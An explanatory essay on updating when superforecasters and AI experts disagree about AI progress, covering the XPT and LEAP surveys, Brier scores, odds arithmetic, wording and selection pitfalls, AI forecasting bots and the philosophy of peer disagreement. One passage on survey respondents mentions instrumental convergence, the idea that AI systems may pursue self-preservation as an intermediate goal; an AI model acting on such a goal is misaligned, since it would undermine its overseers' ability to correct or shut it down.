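# How to update on disagreement between forecasters and domain experts about AI progress

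## Forecasters, domain experts and how their AI forecasts are produced

Anyone who wants a forecast of AI progress can turn to two kinds of people: generalists who have done well in forecasting tournaments, and specialists who work on AI. A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for precisely worded questions and receive scores once the answers come in. The two groups often disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and judge forecasts, brought 89 of the generalists and 80 specialists together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One question was in which year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship of school mathematics. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The generalists had given a 2.3% chance to its happening by then, and the specialists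 in the subject 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

An onlooker in 2022 with their own forecast of, say, 5% could have kept it, since it was close to the midpoint of the two groups' forecasts. They could have gone down to the generalists' 2.3%, because that group had the better-documented record, or up to the specialists' 8.6%, because that group knew the field. Or they could have investigated why the specialists' figure was nearly four times the generalists'. In hindsight, they should obviously have gone well above 8.6%, but that was not obvious in 2022, and a sensible rule for such cases has to work without knowing the result. How much weight each forecast deserved depended on who had produced it and how.

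### The two groups

Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. Those in the XPT earned the title in contests held by the Good Judgment Project, a 2010s research programme. Their record comes mainly from short-run political and economic questions. Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI or to long horizons.

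Superforecasters have years of practice making forecasts that are scored. Seeing their results teaches them calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about one in five of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will occur. They also learn to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust from there. Forecasters call this the outside view. The Good Judgment Project taught it in a training module along with probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid common biases, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But superforecasters usually lack knowledge from inside the field. On the Olympiad question, they could look up how long earlier milestones had taken, but they were unlikely to know which methods were starting to work.

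A domain expert is someone who works on the subject of the question or has published about it, though the exact criteria vary by study. For the XPT, two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. The number answering a given AI question could be much smaller. Hadshar counts nine AI experts behind the forecast of when "advanced AI" would arrive, and five behind a question about artificial general intelligence, few enough that one person changing their mind can noticeably shift the group's forecast.

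Experts know the methods, and they may have seen unpublished results or heard what colleagues plan to try next. But few have had much practice making forecasts that are later scored. A researcher who expects a problem to be solved within two years may never write that date down, so nobody learns how accurate such hunches are. The experts' forecasts also partly reflect who signed up, though this doesn't make them wrong. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

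### How a judgement becomes a number

For a yes-or-no question, a participant states a probability. To forecast when advanced AI would arrive (a system that could, among other things, pass a demanding two-hour Turing test), each XPT participant gave the years before which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of its arrival. The superforecasters' median answers were 2035, 2060 and 2120, and the AI experts' were 2029, 2046 and 2100.

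Respondents also answered the Olympiad question with years, so the 2.3% and the 8.6% describe the early part of a spread of dates. If someone named only the year before which they see a 5% chance, the probability of any earlier date depends on the curve an analyst draws through the few points they gave, which makes the decimal in 2.3% unreliable.

Participants worked for four months, first alone and then in teams, with prizes for good rationales, the written reasons behind a forecast. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because the long-run questions would not be settled for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about those questions, but it does not penalise mistakes that they all share.

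Where the answer does arrive, the usual measure is the Brier score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, a test that compares AI and human forecasters, define it for yes-or-no questions as

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Treated as a yes-or-no question, the Olympiad forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the forecast of 8.6% scores about 0.84. Both are far worse than a coin-flipper's 0.25. Had no AI won by July 2025, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both excellent and hardly different.

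When two groups disagree about an event both think unlikely, their Brier scores barely differ if it doesn't happen. If it does happen, the group that gave it the higher probability gains more than it would have lost on a dozen such questions where the event didn't occur. For scale, superforecasters in the ForecastBench study had an average Brier score of 0.096, and members of the public 0.121.

The score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 if they report 20% and 0.20 if they report 0% to look decisive. If they hedge at 50%, they get 0.25 whatever happens.

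The last step is to combine individual forecasts into one figure for the group. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, the mean is 10.2% and the median, the middle answer, is 3%. One careless or eccentric answer has little effect on the median. Karger and colleagues used it for their 39 superforecasters, each of whom answered at least 20 questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus takes the median on yes-or-no questions and averages whole distributions on numerical ones. Combined forecasts tend to be more accurate than the typical individual's because errors partly cancel, and they were in the XPT. But a reader who sees only the 3% median can't tell that someone answered 40%, and that person may be eccentric or the only one in the group who has seen the relevant result.

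### Odds, priors and likelihood ratios

Odds are a better tool than percentages for working out how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast, and the arithmetic is short.

Take someone who gives a 20% probability to an AI company releasing a new model this month. The probability a person gives to a claim is their credence, and the credence they hold before taking some piece of evidence into account is their prior. To turn it into odds, divide the probability of the claim by the probability of its denial: 20% against 80%, or 1 to 4. Now the company invites journalists to an event. Suppose that companies send such invitations in 60% of the months in which they release a model and in 20% of the months in which they do not. The invitation is then three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That 3 is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

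new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds to a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such months, 20 have a release, and 12 of those also have an invitation. Of the 80 months without a release, 16 have an invitation. So 12 of the 28 months with an invitation have a release, which is 43%.

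The absence of an invitation is also evidence. No invitation arrives in 40% of release months and 80% of other months, a likelihood ratio of one half, so the odds of a release fall to 1 to 8 and the credence to 11%. How much the absence should count depends on how reliably companies send invitations when they have something to release.

The same arithmetic shows how large the Olympiad gap was. The superforecasters' 2.3% is odds of about 1 to 42, and the experts' 8.6% is about 1 to 11, a factor of four. To move from the first figure to the second, a person would have needed evidence four times as likely if AI was about to win gold as if it was not. Moving from 50% to 56.3%, the same distance in percentage points, requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Gaps between probabilities near zero are therefore easy to underrate, although the 2.3% is not a firm estimate, which is a reason to give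 this gap less weight.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now also produce forecasts. They usually consist of a large language model inside a program that makes it do research before it answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes one from the company Cassi AI. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

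AI forecasting systems have improved fast. In the original ForecastBench study, the best model scored 0.122, level with the public and well behind the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, give or take about a year. By July 2026 the institute judged that several systems had probably done so. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, human professionals easily beat the best bots. In the tournament for early 2026, a team of ten professionals still finished ahead over 99 questions, but chance could explain the margin. On 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. The developer of the winning bot had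 spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the parity finding. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are fair. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the comparison with the models of 2026 rests on a statistical extrapolation, a weakness that the institute itself acknowledges. The company also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone. That is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and discuss them from about halfway through the nine days. A more troubling objection is that models may copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. When researchers showed one model the market prices, its forecasts tracked them almost perfectly, and a model that only repeats those prices adds no information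 to them. Even so, the forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, who works with an AI forecasting firm and compares the tournaments to exhibition matches, now thinks that AI is close to human performance. That seems a safe reading for questions that resolve within a few months.

Short-term results don't show how well AI systems forecast AI progress over several years. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the scores in the original study stop at 180 days, and the ten-year forecasts can't be scored until the ten years have passed. Being good at forecasting in general also doesn't guarantee that an AI system is good at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve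 one, and the blog Astral Codex Ten counts this among a run of forecasts that were too low. One such miss is weak evidence, since a calibrated forecaster's 5% events should happen about one time in twenty. But the Olympiad forecasts also underestimated AI, and this time AI forecasters made the same mistake as humans.

A plausible reason is that the standard instructions for Metaculus's in-house bots include the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. A bot that follows this advice will probably lean the same way as a superforecaster on AI questions. Telling it to lean the other way does not help much. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to adopt a fast-progress view just raises all its AI-related numbers without working out what the view implies. An AI forecast that agrees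 with the superforecasters is therefore weaker evidence than a third, independent opinion would be. Long-run and unprecedented events are hard for everyone to forecast, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits to what even skilled forecasters can do with them in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the XPT.

An onlooker today may see three numbers instead of the two they would have seen in 2022, but still has the same work to do. They have to judge whether the groups really disagree about the same event, and how far the gap should move their own forecast. They have to read the experts' reasoning, which often means piecing it together from papers and remarks written for other purposes. Where the experts have published nothing, the onlooker has to judge whether there was nothing to find or nobody had a reason to write an analysis.

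## Checking that the disagreement is real

Two groups can publish different forecasts because they expect different things, or because they answered different questions, answered in different years, or had their answers summarized differently. Only the first kind of difference gives an onlooker a reason to change a forecast, so it makes sense to rule out the others before calculating an update. This means checking whether the forecasts concern the same event under the same resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide how a question is answered), and then whether they have the same date, use the same statistic and come from comparable samples. A mismatch on any of these can also hide a real disagreement.

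### The same event

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

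The dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, and the surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years. The dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. Only the people who got the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the occupations version first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation feel further off. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although both versions were limited to what would be feasible.

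The XPT's superforecasters put the arrival of advanced AI at 2060. AI researchers seem more sceptical than the superforecasters if we use their 2116 forecast, and more optimistic if we use their 2047 forecast. Neither comparison is sound, because "advanced AI" in the XPT had its own list of conditions and was a different event from both of those the researchers forecast.

Subtle changes in wording matter too. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the broader event. Someone who compared one group's answer to the broad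 question with another group's answer to the narrow one could find a twofold gap even if the groups agreed.

### The same resolution criteria

Much of the recent evidence on experts and superforecasters comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated roughly monthly since 2025. In the wave that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because the models had already been released. Someone who knew only the gist of the question might have thought the event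 had just happened and put the probability at 100%. They would have seemed to disagree with both groups by fifty points, but only because they had understood the question differently.

The institute made a subtler error in reporting a LEAP question about the speed of AI progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. A footnote gave a different interpretation, the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

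The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these quantities come apart even for a perfect reasoner. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would recognise it with 90% probability if it happened, and would wrongly announce it with 20% probability if it did not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

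0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%, well above what the person believes about AI itself. A predicted share of votes is different again. Someone certain that progress will not be rapid, but who expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it, will also answer 23%.

At least one panelist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the format by pointing out that a vote can be scored, whereas people may still be arguing in 2030 about how fast progress was. That is a fair reason to include such a question, but titotal's proposal to ask people directly what they believe and add a scoreable question would have served both purposes. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers,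 so panelists who expect less than that have no option to choose. The 23% therefore can't be used as the probability experts assign to rapid progress, and it isn't obvious whether that probability is higher or lower.

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on a vote, since it concerns the year in which more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in its main text as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead requires top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which can be far above the 90th percentile. A difference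 of a few years between a reader's own AGI date and the panel's therefore probably doesn't mean much.

A milestone's criteria can also make a group look more confident in AI than it is. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The superforecasters' earlier date doesn't necessarily mean that they have the most faith in AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of those who named an early date also thought the milestone would mean little, for example because new systems enter every two weeks and one of them might pass by luck.

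### The same date

Forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the surveyed AI researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six.

A shift of that size can make groups appear to disagree. In October 2022, the XPT superforecasters gave a date of 2060. That is 13 years later than the 2047 AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, but the same as the researchers' own forecast from 2022. The events are not identical, so the exact match is partly luck, but most of the apparent disagreement between the two groups could just as well come from comparing forecasts made in different years. The XPT's AI experts also look unusual in this comparison, because their median of 2046 was far earlier than what a much larger group of AI researchers expected in the same year.

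By 2026 even a few weeks could matter. While LEAP's eighth wave was still open, the evaluator METR published a result for a new model that already fell within the range the panel was predicting for the end of the year. The tenth wave closed on 7 July 2026, so an onlooker in December who expects faster progress than both groups did may have newer evidence, and should not move back towards forecasts that the groups might no longer hold.

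### The same statistic

You can ask forecasters how probable an event is within 10, 20 or 50 years, or how many years must pass before it is 10%, 50% or 90% likely. Coherent forecasters would give the same curve either way. Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents between the two methods. Respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on it within 17. The earlier surveys found the same tendency, and nobody knows which method gives more accurate answers.

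The XPT's dates for advanced AI and LEAP's dates for AGI both came from giving participants fixed probabilities and asking for the matching years. Someone who instead fixes the year, by asking how likely AGI is by 2035 for example, may end up more sceptical than both groups for that reason alone. They can check for this by answering the question both ways and resolving any conflict between their answers before comparing them with anyone else's.

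Conditional forecasts are another trap. The median LEAP expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The widely quoted 2050 is thus not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the medians gives

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
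- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This is a rough calculation because the medians of separate answers may not describe any one person's views. Still, comparing the LEAP experts' 2050 date with an unconditional one, such as 2047 from the 2023 survey, makes them look several years less sceptical than they are.

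Shares of people are also easy to mistake for probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the report on LEAP's first three waves, reports that 23% of experts expect AI to saturate the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030. This is the share of experts whose middle forecast was a score of at least 90%. It matches the 23% in the question about rapid progress by coincidence, and neither figure is a probability. If every expert had given saturation a 40% chance, the FrontierMath share would have been zero.

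Comparing group medians can also hide disagreement. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Across the questions that allowed a range of answers, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. If experts and superforecasters are both this divided, a typical expert and a typical superforecaster might still disagree even when the group medians match.

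The largest recorded effect of how a question is asked comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied the XPT. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million. The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so it's unclear which caused the drop. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might protect them to some extent. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal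 capacity, made a similar guess about the tournament's participants, many of whom had settled views before they started. That seems right, but an effect of this size could shrink a thousandfold and still be larger than most gaps between experts and superforecasters. The effect is probably largest for tiny probabilities of events that people have never had to quantify, and much smaller for a question like which year AI will win an Olympiad gold.

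### Comparable samples

The XPT's experts applied to take part. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which relies heavily on the tournament's results. Few busy researchers would give that much time without a strong interest in the subject.

LEAP's organisers looked for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. According to Murphy and colleagues, they listed highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at institutions that shape AI policy. They added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues. LEAP began in June 2025, and 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer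 scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Of 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part. The expert lists held about 4,000 names, but only 280 of those people completed a survey (the other experts joined by routes such as recommendations). Self-selection could therefore distort the expert sample far more than the superforecaster sample. Murphy and colleagues found signs of this: 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, against 18% of invitees. When they reweighted the answers to match the invitees on these and other traits, the main results hardly changed. That is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting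 can correct only for recorded traits. If people who enjoy forecasting AI expect more from it than equally qualified colleagues who ignored the invitation, adjusting for age and employer won't remove the difference.

The choice of whom to invite matters as well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning. They rated statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The mean ratings by group were:

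| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship. The response rate was also only 10%, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But a survey that drew half of its experts from AI safety would very likely report different "expert" forecasts from one that drew a tenth. This doesn't contradict Murphy and colleagues, who found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, because those categories don't separate safety researchers from everyone else.

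### Who becomes an expert

Safety researchers might worry about AI because they have studied it, or they might have studied it because they were already worried. Clancy had to choose between the XPT's two groups to weigh the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics, and gives weight to the second explanation. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them and become experts. Clancy sees no similar reason for people who are too optimistic about catastrophes to join forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general also find out when their forecasts fail, while an expert's daily work may never correct excessive pessimism.

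In support, Clancy cites the tournament's question about natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave this a 0.14% chance by 2100, while the least concerned third gave it 0.01%. Knowing about AI is little help in forecasting asteroid impacts, so the pattern suggests that a general disposition, separate from any evidence about AI, affects these forecasts.

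It doesn't settle which group's disposition is at fault. Clancy recognises that the superforecasters could equally be too optimistic, but rejects this because it seems less plausible. One possible reason they might be too optimistic is that tournaments mostly consist of short-run questions, on which expecting little change is usually right. People with a strong instinct for the status quo may do well there, and their record wouldn't show how that instinct performs on a fast-changing technology. Feedback on rare disasters is also weak, since someone who always gives them too low a probability will look excellent for decades.

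Field's survey doesn't settle the matter either. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that AI systems with different final goals will share some intermediate ones, like self-preservation. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Selection is a good reason to trust experts' high estimates of risk somewhat less than their credentials suggest, but we can't infer from it how much less.

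The same reasoning applies to people who gain from optimism. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years is more likely to start or join an AI company than someone who expects it to take fifty. They then own shares whose value depends on other people expecting the same. Both kinds of selection can push forecasts of the speed of progress upwards, because people who fear AI and people who invest in it both tend to think it will be powerful soon. But they push forecasts of risk in opposite directions. The evidence of such a bias is stronger for company leaders than for ordinary employees. Field's industry respondents were the least convinced that existing methods lead to AGI, and LEAP's industry experts made forecasts similar to those of the other experts.

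### What LEAP has found

In the results published in November 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. For example, the median expert thought that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. Superforecasters expected more progress in drug discovery, where they predicted that AI-discovered drugs would bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

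Company leaders expected far more than either group. Murphy and colleagues summarise their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. These statements fail several of the checks, since they usually come without probabilities or resolution criteria, and Murphy and colleagues measured the gap partly with the flawed question about rapid progress. But the AGI forecasts of 2026 also show a large gap. They imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 of an event that excludes physical work and so is, if anything, easier than what Amodei described. That event counts only once a product is on sale and a majority of panelists agree, which might add a few years but not enough to close the gap, so the disagreement looks real. Leaders have seen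 models that nobody outside their companies has, but they also raise money by promising what those models will do, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it comes from knowledge.

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed and in places reversed. LEAP panelists rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' mean expectation rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which roughly halved the gap. The superforecasters' median year for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts', and both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. In the ninth wave, superforecasters were also more inclined than experts to expect a major harm from AI, meaning an event that kills at least 50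 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the groups were often close on the tenth wave's questions about benefits. For example, both expected US chatbot users to want about $450 to give up AI for a month.

| When | Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
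| October 2022 (XPT) | Median year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Summer 2025 (LEAP) | Mean impact level by 2040 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| April–May 2026 (LEAP) | Mean impact level by 2040 | 7.89 | 8.06 |
| April–May 2026 (LEAP) | Median year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| May–June 2026 (LEAP) | Major harm from AI by 2050 | 70% | 62% |

The experts' date in the table is later in LEAP (2050) than in the XPT (2046), probably because the two studies asked different groups about different events. The XPT's date came from nine AI experts in a tournament that attracted people worried about catastrophe, while LEAP's came from a much larger panel that included many economists and policy specialists. The later date therefore doesn't show that experts became more sceptical between 2022 and 2026. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers the same question in 2022 and 2023, the answer moved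 13 years earlier. The superforecasters' apparent move from 2060 to 2047 is hard to interpret for the same reason, but their shift on the impact scale, where the same people answered the same question twice, is good evidence that they did come to expect more from AI.

The finding that forecasters are more sceptical than experts is therefore specific to particular samples and dates. It held for the XPT in 2022 and, weakly, for LEAP in 2025. Someone who treated it as a rule in 2026 and estimated the experts' view by shifting a superforecaster median towards faster progress would have moved the AGI date in the wrong direction.

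## Whether another person's forecast is a reason to change yours

Suppose the disagreement remains after all these checks. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance learns that a capable forecaster, working from much the same evidence, gives it 10%. The only new thing they have learned is what another person thinks. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether that is a reason to change one's mind. Most start with two equally good judges who share all their evidence. An onlooker who sees superforecasters and experts disagree is in a more complicated position, but the simple case shows what the onlooker would need to know.

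### Moving towards an equally good judge

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. They can all see the total and have agreed on a 20% tip. One works out in their head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. These two have done this many times and were right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is more tired or has drunk more, and neither feels unusually sure. Christensen thinks the first friend should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely. Even philosophers who reject his general position tend to agree with him about this case.

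Christensen applies the same reasoning to forecasts. Two meteorologists with equal past Brier scores study the same data with the same models. One forecasts a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. The first should lower their forecast, because nothing suggests that they read the data better than the second did this time.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal-weight view, on which you should give the opinion of an equally reliable judge as much weight as your own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging close horse races disagree about who won. Elga argues that each should be only 50% confident of being right. If one friend could reasonably stay 70% confident every time they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements that friend would conclude that they had been right about 70 times and the other only 30. They would think themselves much the better judge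 without having checked any results, which Elga finds absurd.

Elga's full rule also covers people who aren't equals. Before working through a question, a forecaster should estimate how likely they are to be right if an adviser disagrees with them, and use that probability as their confidence in their own answer if the disagreement occurs. Someone who expects the adviser to be right in four out of five disagreements should end up only 20% confident in their own answer. This rule is not equivalent to averaging the two forecasts. Simple averaging also has a fault that *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition* (Weber, 2021) demonstrates, which is that the result can depend on whether people exchange views before or after learning a new fact.

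Under the rule, you can still dismiss an absurd answer. If a friend says that each person's share of a modest dinner is $280, you can ignore them, because you would have expected in advance that someone whose answer seems crazy to you is usually the one who made the mistake. But if your friend finds your answer of $28 just as crazy, and each of you was right in half of your past disputes of this kind, you should give both answers equal weight. In disagreements about AI, people on each side often find the other side's number ridiculous.

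Even if reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently, a forecaster who admits that the evidence supports another person's number just as well may struggle to justify acting on their own. Christensen gives the example of two doctors with one very sick patient. The first gives 65% to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the second gives it 35%. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports 35% just as well, ordering the treatment merely because they happened to arrive at 65% seems hard to justify.

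### Who reasoned well

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose two equally able people look at the same evidence, which, properly weighed, supports giving a claim 20%. One gives it 20% and the other 80%. If they split the difference, both go to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who weighed the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the person who didn't.

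On Kelly's alternative, the total-evidence view, they should both consider the original evidence as well as the fact that one of them came to 20% and the other to 80%. The two opinions are about equally strong evidence in opposite directions, but the original evidence still favours the low answer, so the right credence is above 20% but below 50%.

Kelly thinks that even people who have reasoned well should take their critics into account. A mathematician with a correct proof of a famous conjecture should become less sure of it if one colleague after another independently declares it faulty, because people who make mistakes usually don't notice them. The more people reach their views independently, the more their opinions outweigh the original evidence. To show why independence matters, Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most of those in his generation who studied at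 Oxford accepted a certain distinction about truth, while most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it. Many of them had presumably picked up the view from their teachers, so the number of people on each side is weak evidence about who is right. Agreement among a hundred AI forecasters is similarly weak evidence if they read the same few reports and then talked to each other.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that giving both forecasts equal weight doesn't mean discarding the original evidence. Moving to 50% is the correct response to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement. The person who started at 80% still misread the original evidence and should have lowered their forecast even without the disagreement. This answers the charge that two people can make a bad forecast reasonable just by averaging it with another bad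 forecast. It doesn't settle the dispute about the person who started at 20%, who on Christensen's view may have to move all the way to 50%.

Christensen also objects to holding firm. If you may use your own reasoning about a question to judge the people who disagree with you about it, you can always conclude that they are wrong this time, however reliable they usually are. A layperson could dismiss any number of experts that way. Christensen therefore proposes a principle called Independence, under which you set aside the reasoning behind your own opinion when deciding how much someone else's should count.

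Kelly can answer that the total-evidence view permits no such general policy. Only a person who did reason better may move less, and even they have to move somewhat. This also answers Elga's horse-race argument, since nobody may assume 70% in every disagreement. But Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, so a forecaster who has misread the evidence will apply Kelly's standard as confidently as one who hasn't. The standard seems to me useful for judging a forecaster afterwards, but a poor guide to how far to move at the time. Independence is the more useful check in practice. A forecaster can list their reasons for discounting the other side and cross out any that they would drop if they had no opinion on the question.

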